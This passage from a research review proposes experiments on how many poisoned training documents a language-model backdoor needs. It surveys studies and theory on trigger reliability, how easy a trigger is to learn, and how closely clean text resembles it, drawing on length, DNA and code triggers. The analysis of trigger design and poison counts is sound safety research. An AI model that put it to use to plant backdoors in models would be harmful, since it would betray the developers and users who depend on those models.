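The choice of criterion also changes how counterexamples affect the required count k*. If a backdoor has to produce the payload on half of all triggered prompts, k* = c + L, as in the one-weight model. If it only has to reach half of its reliability, k* = L − c, so counterexamples help the attacker until c reaches L. The same runs could therefore show that lower reliability raises k* or lowers it, depending on the criterion.

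#### What each account predicts

The low-interference account predicts roughly what the formula gives. The shortcut account may predict lower relative success when reliability is low. If less reliable triggers are also less available, as *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* suggests, the model might take longer to learn them than the formula implies.

The compression version of the shortcut account predicts a smaller effect. With a perfectly reliable trigger, a rule of C bits that saves s bits per poisoned document pays for itself once k is greater than C/s. A less reliable trigger leaves some uncertainty on every document that contains it, amounting to

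H(R) = −R · log₂ R − (1 − R) · log₂(1 − R)

bits each, so the condition becomes

k > C / (s − H(R)/R).

If a payload has a one-in-a-million chance of starting without the trigger, s is about 20 bits. Compared with a fully reliable trigger, one that is 50% reliable then requires only 11% more poisoned documents, and one that is 10% reliable requires 31% more. By this reasoning, an unreliable trigger is still well worth learning, even though the payload follows it less often.

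Memorization is harder to detect from the average payload rate. At 50% reliability, a model that had memorized individual documents might also produce the payload on about half of all new prompts, those most similar to a poisoned document. Sampling many completions per prompt should reveal the difference. If every prompt had the same 50% probability of producing the payload, the rates measured from 20 completions per prompt would have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. If the model had memorized documents, many prompts would have rates near 0% or 100%. Such a model should also produce the payload after openings from poisoned documents and continue normally after openings from counterexamples, however many counterexamples there are.

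Counterexamples are therefore a good test for memorization. A result below the formula's prediction would favour the shortcut account over the low-interference account, but the optimizer could also cause it, because documents with conflicting continuations make training updates noisier.

### Results with correctly labelled triggers

The closest existing experiment in a language model is in *MetaBackdoor*, by Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026). Their trigger was the length of the input, and in the simplest version the payload was a fixed label in a classification task. Some models learned to respond to one exact length, some to a range of lengths, and some to any length above a minimum. Wen and colleagues then added inputs that met the length condition but had correct labels.

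| Correctly labelled triggered inputs | Reliability with 300 poisoned inputs | Success, exact length | Success, range | Success, minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 94% | 96.9% | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| 50 | 86% | 96.7% | 96.2% | 96.4% |
| 100 | 75% | 78.1% | 86.7% | 94.9% |

The values in the reliability column are correct only if these runs used the default of 300 poisoned inputs. The closeness of 75% and 78.1% for the exact length probably means little. A clean model assigned the target label to 25% of the inputs, and a classifier that always picks the most likely label could reach 100% at any reliability above one half.

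The same 100 counterexamples hardly affected the minimum-length trigger. Wen and colleagues suggest that a model can combine evidence over many lengths and treat the counterexamples as outliers, which it can't do for a single length. However, two of the unrounded figures for the exact-length trigger, 96.88% and 78.12%, equal 31/32 and 25/32, which suggests a small test set. With 32 inputs, the standard error at 78% would be about 7 percentage points. The comparison also lacks runs with 100 extra ordinary inputs, and no run increased the poison and the counterexamples together.

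Li, Koren and colleagues reduced the trigger's reliability more crudely in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021). They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and used a detection method to pick out the 20% of examples most likely to be poisoned. Shuffling the labels of those examples lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 30%, while accuracy on clean images fell by less than 2 points. The selected examples included clean images too, so it is unclear how reliably the trigger still predicted the payload.

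No published study appears to have varied trigger reliability in pretraining.

#### A reliable trigger can still fail

Clarke and colleagues show that a trigger can predict the payload perfectly in training and still often fail to produce it at test time. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a small classifier of handwritten digits with 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that had a white patch in one corner and the label 7. The other training images were 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s with correct labels and no patch. When they put the patch on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified only 9.8% of them as 7s. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 more 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%.

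In the original data, a 0 with a patch could have been labelled 7 because of the patch or because it was a 0. Clean 0s rule out the second explanation. Clarke and colleagues note a parallel in the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning, where an animal learns less about one cue if a second cue already predicts the outcome. The animal learns more about the first cue if the second is also presented without the outcome.

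They capture this with a regression that has one feature for the task and one for the trigger. With k poisoned examples and n clean ones, the share of the behavior that the model passes on to triggered prompts is

1 / (1 + B/k + B/(A + q·n)).

A and B are the penalties on relying on the task and the trigger, respectively, measured in examples, and q is the similarity between the clean and poisoned examples, from 0 to 1. With the illustrative values A = 50 and B = 1,500, and with q = 1 and k = 5,000 poisoned examples, the share rises from 3% without clean data to 76% with 100,000 clean examples. Even with unlimited clean data, the share cannot exceed k/(k + B), which is 77% here, so a minimum amount of poison is still necessary.

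The regression suggests that the amount of clean data stops mattering once there is plenty of it. In pretraining, the model already trains on millions of ordinary documents that begin like the poisoned ones but don't continue into gibberish. In fine-tuning, however, counterexamples might strengthen a backdoor by showing the task without the payload. This is another reason to run the control with ordinary documents.

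### Triggers that are harder to compute

The shortcut account also depends on the trigger being simple, so a second set of runs should keep reliability and rarity fixed and make the trigger harder to recognize.

Rarity is hard to keep fixed when the triggers are very different. A made-up word may never occur in clean text, but a property such as document length will occur by chance. If one document in a thousand has the property, the standard corpus for a 600M model contains about 12,000 natural counterexamples, assuming 1,000 tokens per document. With 250 poisoned documents, reliability would be about 2%. Combinations of words have a different problem, because if two words always appear together, the model can respond to either one and ignore the other.

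One solution is to use the same set of words for every trigger and change only the rule. Suppose 500 documents each contain two made-up words, one near the beginning and one just before the continuation. Each word is either A or B. Half of the documents continue with the payload, according to one of three rules:

| Rule for the payload | Pairs with the payload | Pairs that continue normally | What the model must do |
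|---|---|---|---|
| First word is A | AA, AB | BA, BB | Recognize one word |
| Both words are A | AA | AB, BA, BB | Combine two words |
| The words match | AA, BB | AB, BA | Compare distant parts of the input |

Each rule is 100% reliable, and each version has 250 poisoned documents. The rest of the corpus contains neither word. Under the matching rule, neither word predicts anything on its own.

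The shortcut account predicts that k* rises from the top of the table to the bottom. Memorization predicts little change, because the model could store the documents equally well under any rule. The low-interference account predicts little change from the rest of the corpus, which never contains the words. But under the matching rule, the poisoned and normal documents share words, so their updates conflict more. A modest rise in k* there wouldn't refute the low-interference account. Repeating the runs with four times as much clean text would show whether the harder rules also make the backdoor more vulnerable to dilution.

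#### Input length as a trigger

MetaBackdoor is the best existing evidence on an unusual trigger. With only 90 poisoned inputs, its length trigger worked on 91% of test inputs on average, with a spread of 8 points. The success rate came close to 100% once poison made up about 5% of the data. In a separate comparison, it was close to 100% for every model size from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

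Wen and colleagues checked that the model had not learned something else about long inputs. They took inputs of 30 to 60 tokens, well below the trigger length, and tripled the distances between tokens in the model's internal position numbers without changing the text. The model then chose the target label every time, compared with 24% of the time for unaltered inputs. Adding hidden padding tokens had no effect. The model had evidently learned to respond to the distance between tokens.

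For comparison, Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, used one-word triggers with the single word "Sure" as the payload, and found that success levelled off at about 50 poisoned examples. The result was largely the same for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and for models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Because the payloads, models and training recipes all differed, this comparison doesn't show that length is about twice as hard to learn as a word.

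Common words such as "make" worked about as well as rare ones, even though ordinary prompts often contain "make". Reliability can still be important, because Tan and colleagues always put the trigger at the end of the prompt, where "make" is unusual. Reliability has to be calculated for the feature the model uses, which may be the word together with its position.

Wen and colleagues also made a trigger that required both the token "cf" at the start and a long input. They trained on 3,000 clean inputs, 300 with only "cf", 300 that were only long, and 300 with both. The model began to respond to "cf" even in short inputs. It had seen as many counterexamples for "cf" as for length but still relied too heavily on "cf", as the shortcut account would predict. Adding more normal examples near the length boundary largely fixed this.

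### Measuring ease before the poisoning

The explanation that backdoors need few examples because triggers are easy to learn is circular if the only evidence that a trigger is easy is that its backdoor needed few examples. Some of the best-known evidence has this problem.

Li and colleagues trained image classifiers on data from nine backdoor attacks, with 10% of the images poisoned. In every case, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, and for six attacks it was almost zero after two passes over the data. They concluded that the backdoor is easier to learn than the clean task, and that stronger attacks are easier to learn. The result fits the shortcut account. It counts against the idea that the network stores each poisoned image separately, which would not obviously be faster for poisoned images than for clean ones. But the poisoned images shared a trigger and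 usually a label, so the network was trained on the same association thousands of times. The loss also fell faster when the poison fraction was higher, so learning speed depends on the amount of poison as well as on the trigger.

The definition of feature strength that Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues proposed in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) has a similar limitation. Let g(k) be the average output of models on examples with a certain feature when k training examples contain it. The strength of the feature is then

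s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

or how much one more example changes the output. They estimated this by training 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 for each attack. The backdoor appeared to be the strongest feature in seven of eight settings. In the eighth, which had 5% poison, its strength was close to zero because the backdoor already worked so well that more examples made no difference. The backdoor stood out again once they trained on random 30% subsets.

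This definition works well for its original purpose of finding poisoned images. But it does little to explain k*, because a feature whose output rises steeply with each added example will, by definition, reach any given success rate after few examples.

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, show how to avoid the circularity. They measured how easy a feature was in a separate task, then used that measurement to predict how a model would behave in the main one. Their measure, called minimum description length, adds up the model's surprise while it learns to detect the feature:

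ease cost = Σ −log₂ p(label i | model trained on earlier examples).

In practice, they retrained the model after each block of examples instead of after every example. A model that quickly learns to detect the feature has a low total.

In their synthetic task, an easy but misleading feature usually appeared together with the feature that determined the correct label. The experimenters added up to 50% counterexamples, which had only the misleading feature. When the correct feature was the presence of a certain symbol, its description length was 0.29 kilobits, and the network learned to use it with just 0.1% counterexamples. When the correct feature was that the first and last symbols matched, its description length was 398 kilobits, and the network kept making mistakes even with many counterexamples.

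Lovering and colleagues repeated the test on language models with 20 pairs of features. The easier the correct feature was relative to the misleading one, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, an older model, and −0.50 for GPT-2, which predicts the next token as current language models do. They caution that they did not show that relative ease causes models to need fewer counterexamples. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports a similar bias toward easier features when models learn from rewards.

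The comparison with backdoors is inexact because the model in these experiments could fit the counterexamples by using the correct feature. When counterexamples to a backdoor are assigned at random, there is no better rule, and the model can only learn how often the payload follows the trigger.

#### A test on a clean model

The same approach would work for backdoors. Experimenters could train a clean model on a harmless task in which half of the documents satisfy the trigger rule and end with one ordinary word, while the other half don't satisfy it and end with another. The model's total surprisal during training would measure how hard the rule is for it to learn. Experimenters would then rank the triggers by this measure and predict the order of their k* values before training the poisoned models.

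The ease test should use the same architecture, tokenizer and learning rate as the main experiment. If the models are trained from scratch, it should cover several clean checkpoints, because a comparison that is nearly impossible for a new model may be easy halfway through pretraining. An alternative that takes less compute is to test whether a simple linear classifier can read the feature from the model's internal values. Hermann and colleagues describe earlier work in which networks trained on two equally predictive features usually relied on the one that a linear classifier could read more easily before training. In the MetaBackdoor experiments, a linear classifier could easily distinguish long inputs from short ones in the early layers of a clean model. Length may therefore be a much simpler trigger for a language model than it seems to a person.

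A test of how easily the trigger can be extracted from a model would also reflect the trigger's reliability if the test were run after the poisoning. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) trained small networks on synthetic text and then measured how easily a misleading feature could be extracted from them. Features that weren't needed to determine the correct label became harder to extract as their correlation with the label weakened.

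The balanced task removes the trigger's rarity and almost all of the competing text. If the difficulty of learning each trigger in this task predicted k* across triggers, the shortcut account would gain real support, because difficulty measured without dilution would explain learning under dilution. A sceptic could object that learning a harmless association is so similar to learning a backdoor that one would predict the other under any explanation, but the differences in rarity and competing text weaken this objection. If triggers of very different difficulty needed the same number of poisoned documents, simplicity could not be the main reason why a few hundred are enough.

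## Varying how much clean data resembles the trigger

A trigger can be perfectly reliable and still resemble ordinary text. For example, a made-up word ending in "-ation" may appear only in poisoned documents, but millions of clean documents contain the same ending followed by normal prose. Only the low-interference account predicts that such resemblance clearly raises k*. Experimenters can therefore test it against the shortcut account by keeping the trigger out of the clean data and varying how much of that data resembles the trigger.

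### Three ways to measure closeness

The simplest way to measure resemblance is to count how many of the trigger's tokens a clean passage contains, or how often each of them occurs in the corpus. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024), a study of memorization in language models, summarizes the frequencies of a passage's tokens by their mean, median, quartiles and extremes. If four of a trigger's five tokens are very rare and the other is very common, the median frequency is low and the maximum is high, and it isn't obvious which of them matters for k*.

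Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. The strings "velkorin" and "velkorim" are one character edit apart, although a tokenizer may split them into quite different tokens. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* measures the distance in characters so that two tokenizations of the same text count as identical.

The third measure is the cosine of the angle between a clean model's internal vectors for the trigger and for a clean passage, each taken at the last position. A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. Subtracting the average vector for ordinary text first helps, because otherwise almost any two passages may look similar. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* uses a related measure, counting passages whose embeddings have a cosine of at least 0.8, and then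 looks for small edit distances among those. That order would miss most neighbours of a trigger, because the embedding of a whole passage mainly reflects its subject and hardly changes with one odd word.

What the low-interference account really depends on is how far training on one text changes the output for another. Peinemann and colleagues write this down for a network that trains on squared error in very small steps. The output f(x) changes at the rate

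−Σ (f(x_i) − y_i) · K(x, x_i),

where the sum covers the training examples, y_i is the right output for example i, and K(x, x_i) is the overlap between the parameter changes that would raise the output on x and on x_i. If K is zero for the trigger and every clean example, clean training can't touch the backdoor. In a language model, one could estimate the overlap by training briefly on near-trigger text and recording how far the payload's log-probability drops after the real trigger. This takes more work than calculating a cosine, but doing it for a few dozen passages would show which of the three measures predicts interference best.

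Near-triggers in clean text probably weaken a backdoor gradually less as they become less similar to the trigger. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) trained a model on ten near-copies of a passage, then tested whether its training on the original could be detected. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection, the score was 0.90 with exact copies, 0.87 with four tokens replaced in each copy, and 0.68 with about a third of the tokens replaced. A single copy scored 0.59, so the copies with a third of their tokens replaced gave almost 30% of the improvement that exact copies gave over a single copy. These near-copies strengthened a memory, whereas near-triggers would weaken a backdoor, but there is no obvious reason why the effect should fade differently.

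### A trigger whose parts occur only separately

Suppose each trigger is a pair of made-up words, such as "velkor dupram", and the payload is a switch to German. In the poisoned documents, both words come right before the switch. In clean documents, either word may occur alone, followed by normal English, but the pair never occurs. German therefore always follows the pair, however often each word occurs alone in the clean data.

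Experimenters would assign each pair at random to one of four groups, in which the clean data contains neither word, only the first, only the second, or both in separate documents. They could also randomly choose how often the included words occur, say between one document in a million and one in a thousand. Random assignment matters because naturally common words differ from rare ones in many other ways that could change k*, such as having more meanings, more typical positions and more predictable continuations.

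Several details could spoil the comparison. If only some groups have made-up words in their clean text, the corpora also differ in how much odd text they contain, so the other groups need the same number of documents with unrelated made-up words. The single words should also occur where the trigger does, because Tan and colleagues' results with "make" suggest that a word common only in the middle of sentences may not be a close neighbour of the same word at the end of a paragraph. Each word should split into the same tokens alone as it does in the pair, and a search for stray copies of the pair should cover both the raw text and the tokenized corpus.

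The number of triggers matters more here than the number of test prompts, because each trigger contributes only one value of k*. An experiment needs about 47 triggers to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4 between a word's frequency and k*, and about 160 to have the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.22. Widening the range of frequencies is the easiest way to make the correlation stronger.

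### A DNA trigger that never took hold

No published study appears to have run this experiment. The closest evidence comes from Koilakos and colleagues, who poisoned two kinds of model with versions of the same three DNA triggers and found that one trigger worked in one kind of model but never in the other. The triggers were a TATA box, a signal found near the start of many genes; a binding site for CTCF, a protein that helps to organize the genome; and a nullomer, a sequence that occurs in none of the training genomes. The payload was a run of about 1,000 letter As after the first two triggers and a short repeating sequence after the nullomer.

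GENERator, the larger model with 800 million parameters, reads DNA in blocks of six letters, so the TATA trigger, ACGCCTATATAT, becomes two tokens, ACGCCT and ATATAT. This pair occurred 462 times in the original data. Koilakos and colleagues removed every occurrence, so in training the pair always preceded the payload. The backdoor still never formed, even though poison made up 2% of the training samples by the end.

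Their explanation is the last token. ATATAT is the third most common of the 4,096 possible blocks and occurred about 31 million times in the training data, almost always without ACGCCT before it. They compared the triggers by an exposure ratio,

ρ = poisoned examples / natural occurrences of the trigger's last token.

| Trigger in GENERator | Tokens | ρ | Probability of the payload's first token, clean model | Same, poisoned model | Poison at which success passed 80% |
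|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TATA box | 2 | 0.00087 | 0.0014 | 0.0021 | Never, up to 2% |
| CTCF site | 3 | 0.0045 | 0.0005 | 0.999 | About 0.55% |
| Nullomer | 4 | 0.0039 | 0.0003 | 0.998 | About 0.80% |

If the model had ignored ACGCCT and learned only how often each token follows ATATAT, the roughly 27,000 poisoned examples would have added 27,000/31,000,000, or about 0.0009, to the payload's probability, raising it from 0.0014 to about 0.0023. The measured value in the first row is 0.0021, so the model behaved almost exactly as if the trigger were ATATAT alone, with 31 million counterexamples.

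This result is hard to explain by the full trigger's reliability, which was 100% in all three cases. The low-interference account predicts it for a trigger with a very common part. The shortcut account could also explain it if a feature has to be easy to pick out as well as reliable, since the pair was evidently harder to pick out than its last token. On that view, the model used the last token, which had a reliability of only 0.09%, so the poisoning should fail on any account. The result therefore counts against explanations based on reliability alone, but not against every version of the shortcut account.

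It is less clear why the model didn't learn to use ACGCCT. Koilakos and colleagues replaced each token of the trigger in turn and measured how much the clean model's next-token prediction shifted, in nats (units of surprise based on natural logarithms). Replacing ATATAT shifted it by 0.295 nats and replacing ACGCCT by 0.107. They conclude that ACGCCT, the first token, contributes too little for the model to base an exception on it. But the test used the clean model, so it shows what the model relied on before poisoning, not what it could have learned to rely on. The CTCF backdoor worked even though replacing the first token of its trigger had nearly the same effect, 0.113 nats.

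Token frequency also differs by less than the three orders of magnitude that Koilakos and colleagues give for ATATAT and the last token of the CTCF trigger. Their figure describes rank, which is third for ATATAT and around 1,000th for the CTCF token. The natural counts are about 31 million for ATATAT and a few million at most for the other two tokens, so they differ by a factor of roughly 5 to 30. If the poison needed rose in proportion to that count, the TATA trigger would need roughly 3% to 16% poison, but the experiment stopped at 2%. It therefore shows only that the TATA trigger needed more than about four times as much poison as the CTCF site.

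With only three triggers and one run for each, many other differences between the triggers could explain the results. The trigger that failed has the fewest tokens. In natural sequences, its last token is most often followed by another copy of itself, so the poison has an unusually strong prediction to override. The nullomer also had a different payload, which may be why it needed more poison than the CTCF site even though its full sequence never occurs naturally.

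#### The same motif read letter by letter

Evo 2 reads one letter at a time, and in a 100-million-parameter version the TATA trigger worked on all 50 test prompts in which real DNA preceded it. Koilakos and colleagues take this as support for their explanation, since Evo 2 has no token for the common six-letter block. However, the result also shows that counting the last token isn't enough. The Evo 2 trigger ends in T, which makes up about a quarter of the 23.6 billion letters in the training data. With 1% poison, ρ would be about 0.000005, far below the value at which the trigger failed in GENERator. A model that reads single letters presumably has to combine many of them before it can predict anything, so it may represent the last dozen letters as a unit. If so, the trigger's success depends on how common similar internal states are rather than how common the last token is.

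Mutated triggers support the same conclusion. In GENERator, Koilakos and colleagues changed one or two letters within a single token of the trigger. Both changes replace one token with another, so a measure based on shared tokens treats them as equal. But the nullomer backdoor activated on 86% of prompts with one changed letter and 49% with two. For the CTCF site, the figures were 54% and 27%. The model had apparently learned that tokens with similar spelling are similar. Edit distance captures this similarity, unlike a count of shared tokens.

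#### Thresholds between 0.35% and 1%

None of the triggers had a detectable effect in either model until poison made up about 0.35% of the training samples, and those that worked were close to full success by 1%. That is thousands of poisoned samples, far more than the 250 documents that were enough for Souly and colleagues. One possible reason is that clean data interfered more with these triggers. GENERator trained on about 22 billion tokens with a vocabulary of 4,096 blocks, so an average block occurred more than 5 million times, and no trigger could consist of truly rare tokens. But the thresholds could also be high because Koilakos and colleagues counted only completions that matched the payload exactly. They trained each kind of model on only one amount of data, so the thresholds could depend on either the fraction or the number of poisoned samples. They also concentrated the poison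 towards the end of training, which they say probably made the backdoors easier to plant.

Their fine-tuning experiment comes closer to varying the number of clean neighbours. They took 50,000 stretches of human DNA, 17,196 of which covered CTCF sites, and poisoned a growing share of those sites. Many of the untouched sites presumably contained a sequence close to the trigger, followed by normal DNA. With 1,720 poisoned sites and 15,476 untouched ones, the backdoor worked 76% of the time. Natural sites that differed from the trigger in up to five letters never set it off at that point, but they did so 32% of the time when every CTCF site was poisoned. Each step both added poison and removed clean neighbours, so we can't separate the two effects. A quick and informative follow-up would be to keep 1,720 poisoned sites and vary only the number of untouched ones, from zero to 15,476.

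### Ninety-six words in one line of code

In *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested many more triggers on models that summarize computer code. Every trigger was the same line of code except for one word. They tried 96 six-letter words, each of which occurred in 0.1% to 1% of the 10,000 training examples, and trained a separate model for each word with 10 poisoned examples. The payload was a fixed sentence in place of the summary.

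The backdoor tended to work less often when the trigger word was more common. The correlation between word frequency and success rate was −0.22 for the model CodeT5, −0.40 for PLBART and −0.11 for CodeT5+, where it was not statistically significant because the backdoor worked at least 88% of the time with every word. With six symbols that never occurred in the training data, the backdoor worked more often than with the average word in 17 of 18 runs.

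The direction fits the low-interference account, but word frequency explains only about 16% of the variation in PLBART and 5% in CodeT5. These low figures may reflect the design more than the mechanism. The frequencies span only a factor of ten, the rest of the line was identical in every trigger, and the models had already seen all of these words in earlier training. The frequencies also weren't assigned at random. Rarity can't be the only factor, because ordinary-looking file paths worked far better than a rare string (92.7% against 10.5%) in the agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned.

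Wang, Yang and colleagues also kept the number of poisoned examples at 20 while the dataset grew. With the original line of code as the trigger, the backdoor worked more than 60% of the time in CodeT5 and CodeT5+ for datasets of 100,000 to 300,000 examples. With all 454,451 examples, it worked less than 3% of the time. In datasets of 10,000, nine poisoned examples were enough for both models. So k* rose from at most 9 to more than 20 as the data grew 45-fold, which implies an exponent above 0.2.

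The rarest token in that line, "println", occurs in about 1% of the examples, so the number of clean examples containing it grew from roughly 100 to 4,500. If k* had risen in proportion, 20 poisoned examples would probably have failed well before the dataset reached 300,000 examples. The results suggest that k* did rise, but less than proportionally, perhaps because the model can recognize the line as a whole. Larger datasets also meant more training steps here, so interference is only one possible cause of the increase.

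### Trigger strength and overlap in theory

Theoretical work on backdoors describes resemblance more precisely, as how much the clean data varies in the direction of the trigger. It treats the trigger as a shift of length s that the attacker adds to a vector of inputs. Some results assume that a fixed fraction of the data is poisoned, and others that a fixed number of examples are, which changes what they imply about k*.

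The 2023 theory of Wang, Kundu and colleagues assumes a fraction, ρ. Apart from constants, the error on triggered inputs is at most

r/ρ + (h/ρ)^α,

where r is the model's ordinary error on the training distribution, α is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how they measure error, and h is the share of clean data that lies at least s/4 from its class average along the trigger's direction. In other words, h measures how much clean data resembles the trigger. With k poisoned examples among n, ρ is k/n and the second term becomes (hn/k)^α. Since hn is the number of clean examples near the trigger, this term is small only when the poison clearly outnumbers its neighbours. The first term becomes rn/k, which usually grows with n, so the bound can't explain a flat k* even for a trigger with no neighbours.

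Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, also assume a fixed fraction, but they calculate what the model learns instead of a bound. They study simple classifiers on data with many dimensions, where each of two classes follows a bell curve. The model's alignment with the trigger, meaning how strongly its weights point in the trigger's direction, is

alignment = A·s / (B + C·s²).

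The alignment rises with the trigger's strength in training, s, peaks at s = √(B/C), and then falls. With A = C = 0.05 and B = 1, for example, it is 0.048 at a strength of 1, peaks at 0.112 at about 4.5, and returns to 0.048 at 20. A very strong trigger makes the poisoned examples so easy to classify that a small weight is enough, so training does not increase the weight further. The same peak appeared in an image classifier trained with 5% poison.

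Flynn and colleagues vary the trigger's strength in training but keep it fixed at test time, which is why their result seems to contradict Wang, Kundu and colleagues, who find that a stronger trigger is always better. If the trigger has strength s in both training and testing, its effect on a test input is s times the alignment, or A·s²/(B + C·s²), which rises steadily with s and levels off at A/C. This is the relevant case for text, where the trigger is normally the same string in training and testing.

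Flynn and colleagues also find that a trigger works best in the direction in which clean data varies least, and from their formulas one can work out how much poison this saves. When the poison fraction is small, the fraction needed for a given alignment is roughly proportional to

λ + g·V,

where V is the variance of the clean data along the trigger, λ is the penalty on large weights and g is a constant. Reducing V to zero still leaves λ, so the attacker needs a constant fraction even if no clean text resembles the trigger. The reason is the same as in the one-weight model with a penalty on the average loss.

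#### From one strong example to many weak ones

Peinemann and colleagues fix the number of poisoned examples at one and ask how strong it has to be. For a linear classifier, write L for the penalty on large weights, R for the length of the longest clean input and τ for the overlap, which is the largest cosine between the trigger and any clean input. One example is then enough if

s > ½ · [nτR + √((nτR)² + 4L)].

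If no clean input overlaps with the trigger, the right-hand side is √L for any n. Otherwise, it grows almost in proportion to n once nτR is large. With L = R = 1 and an overlap of only 0.001, the strength needed is 1.05 for 100 clean examples, 10.1 for 10,000, and 1,000 for a million.

The same argument gives a count. While the classifier still gets the poison wrong, each of k identical poisoned examples pushes it towards the trigger with strength s, and clean examples push back by at most nτR in total. The poison wins if

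k > nτR/s + L/s².

Peinemann and colleagues don't take this step. The result has the same form as k* = qn + L from the one-weight model, with overlap replacing natural uses of the trigger.

This guarantee covers the attacker's worst case, in which every clean example counteracts the poison as strongly as possible. The effects of real clean examples partly cancel out, and many examples stop counteracting the poison once the classifier gets them right. In tests on seven ordinary datasets, Peinemann and colleagues found that much weaker poisoned examples were enough. So their theorem proves that k* can stay flat without overlap, but not that k* has to rise with overlap.

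| Theory | How it measures poison | More clean data along the trigger | No clean data along the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Kundu and colleagues | Fixed fraction | The trigger must be stronger | A trigger of any strength works |
| Flynn and colleagues | Fixed fraction | Alignment falls | Alignment is highest, but still depends on the fraction |
| Peinemann and colleagues | One example | Strength needed grows with n | Strength needed is constant |

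In images, an attacker can compensate for having few poisoned examples by using a brighter patch. Text triggers are harder to strengthen because a token is either present or absent, its embedding is the same every time, and most language models rescale their internal vectors at every layer, which limits how far one word can stand out. The nearest equivalent is a longer trigger. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that adding six to ten words to their line of code worked better than adding one to five, but each added word also has its own near matches in the clean data. Because trigger strength is more or less fixed, an attacker has to offset any increase in overlap with clean data by adding poisoned documents, so k* is the right thing to measure in a language model.

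### What should happen as the corpus grows

For the pairs of made-up words, the one-weight model needs three weights: one for each word and one for the pair. Let m₁ and m₂ be the numbers of clean documents that contain only the first or only the second word. Let p be the strength of the signal from the pair as a unit, compared with that of a single word. The required count is then

k* = 1 / [1/(L + m₁) + 1/(L + m₂) + p²/L].

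The next table uses L = 400 and assumes that each word found in clean text appears in one document in 10,000. The model treats the words separately (p = 0) except in the last column.

| Clean documents | Neither word occurs | Only one word occurs | Both occur, separately | Both occur, with a pair signal of p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 200 | 222 | 250 | 216 |
| 4 million | 200 | 267 | 400 | 320 |
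| 16 million | 200 | 333 | 1,000 | 615 |
| 64 million | 200 | 378 | 3,400 | 1,088 |

If low interference is the explanation, k* should stay flat as the data grows for a trigger with no near neighbours, but rise until it is nearly proportional to the data for a trigger with many. This prediction best separates low interference from the other accounts. One common word in the trigger is not enough to produce that rise, because the model can rely on the rare word instead, and k* at most doubles. Likewise, in the DNA trigger, a very common ATATAT could block the backdoor only if the model made little use of ACGCCT, or if ACGCCT was also too common to help.

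A flat line at the largest corpus sizes wouldn't rule out interference, because k* levels off at L/p² (1,600 in the last column) if the model can represent the pair as a unit. The smallest corpora therefore need to be small enough to show k* rising. Between 1 and 64 million documents, the exponent would be about 0.63 in the fourth column and 0.39 in the fifth. With a 20% error in each k*, the exponent's standard error would be about 0.07, so both exponents would be easy to distinguish from zero.

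Common words could also raise k* under the shortcut account, since the model would have to learn a combination instead of a single odd word. But learning the combination should be equally hard at any corpus size. If k* is plotted against the amount of clean data on logarithmic scales, the lines for triggers with and without neighbours would be parallel under the shortcut account and move apart under low interference. Under memorization, both lines would rise together.

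If the lines move apart, one more set of runs would confirm the cause. These runs would train on 64 million documents but include each word only 100 times, as in the smallest corpus. Under low interference, k* should fall from 3,400 back to about 250.

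## Diluting the poison and comparing it with memorized text

If a backdoor were ordinary memorized text, it should weaken as the corpus grows, as memorized text does. Souly and colleagues found that whether a backdoor works depends on the number of poisoned documents, almost regardless of the amount of clean data. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, found that models memorized a text less strongly when the same number of copies appeared in a larger corpus. At face value, these results count against the idea that backdoors are ordinary memorized text, but several differences between the studies may explain part of the conflict.

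### What the Hubble models remember

Wei and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens of web text. For each combination, they trained a standard model and one whose corpus also contained inserted texts, such as book passages, invented biographies, chat logs and test questions. They randomly assigned each text to appear between 0 and 256 times and removed web documents that overlapped with the insertions to keep the counts accurate. The inserted text came to 80 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger.

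Naturally repeated text would have been a poorer guide, because someone who relied on it might conclude that repetition hardly matters. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) compared how often texts occur in a corpus with the model's loss on them. The correlations were all between −0.08 and 0.06 in five models from the OLMo-2 and Pythia families.

With the number of copies fixed, the 8B model memorized less on nearly all tasks after training on 500 billion tokens than after training on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues show this comparison mostly as curves, but give exact detection scores for the larger corpus. Each score is the probability that a randomly chosen inserted text has a lower loss than one the model never trained on, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

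| Text and model (500 billion tokens) | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book passages, 1B | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Book passages, 8B | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Biographies, 1B | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Biographies, 8B | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Test questions, 1B | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
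| Test questions, 8B | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

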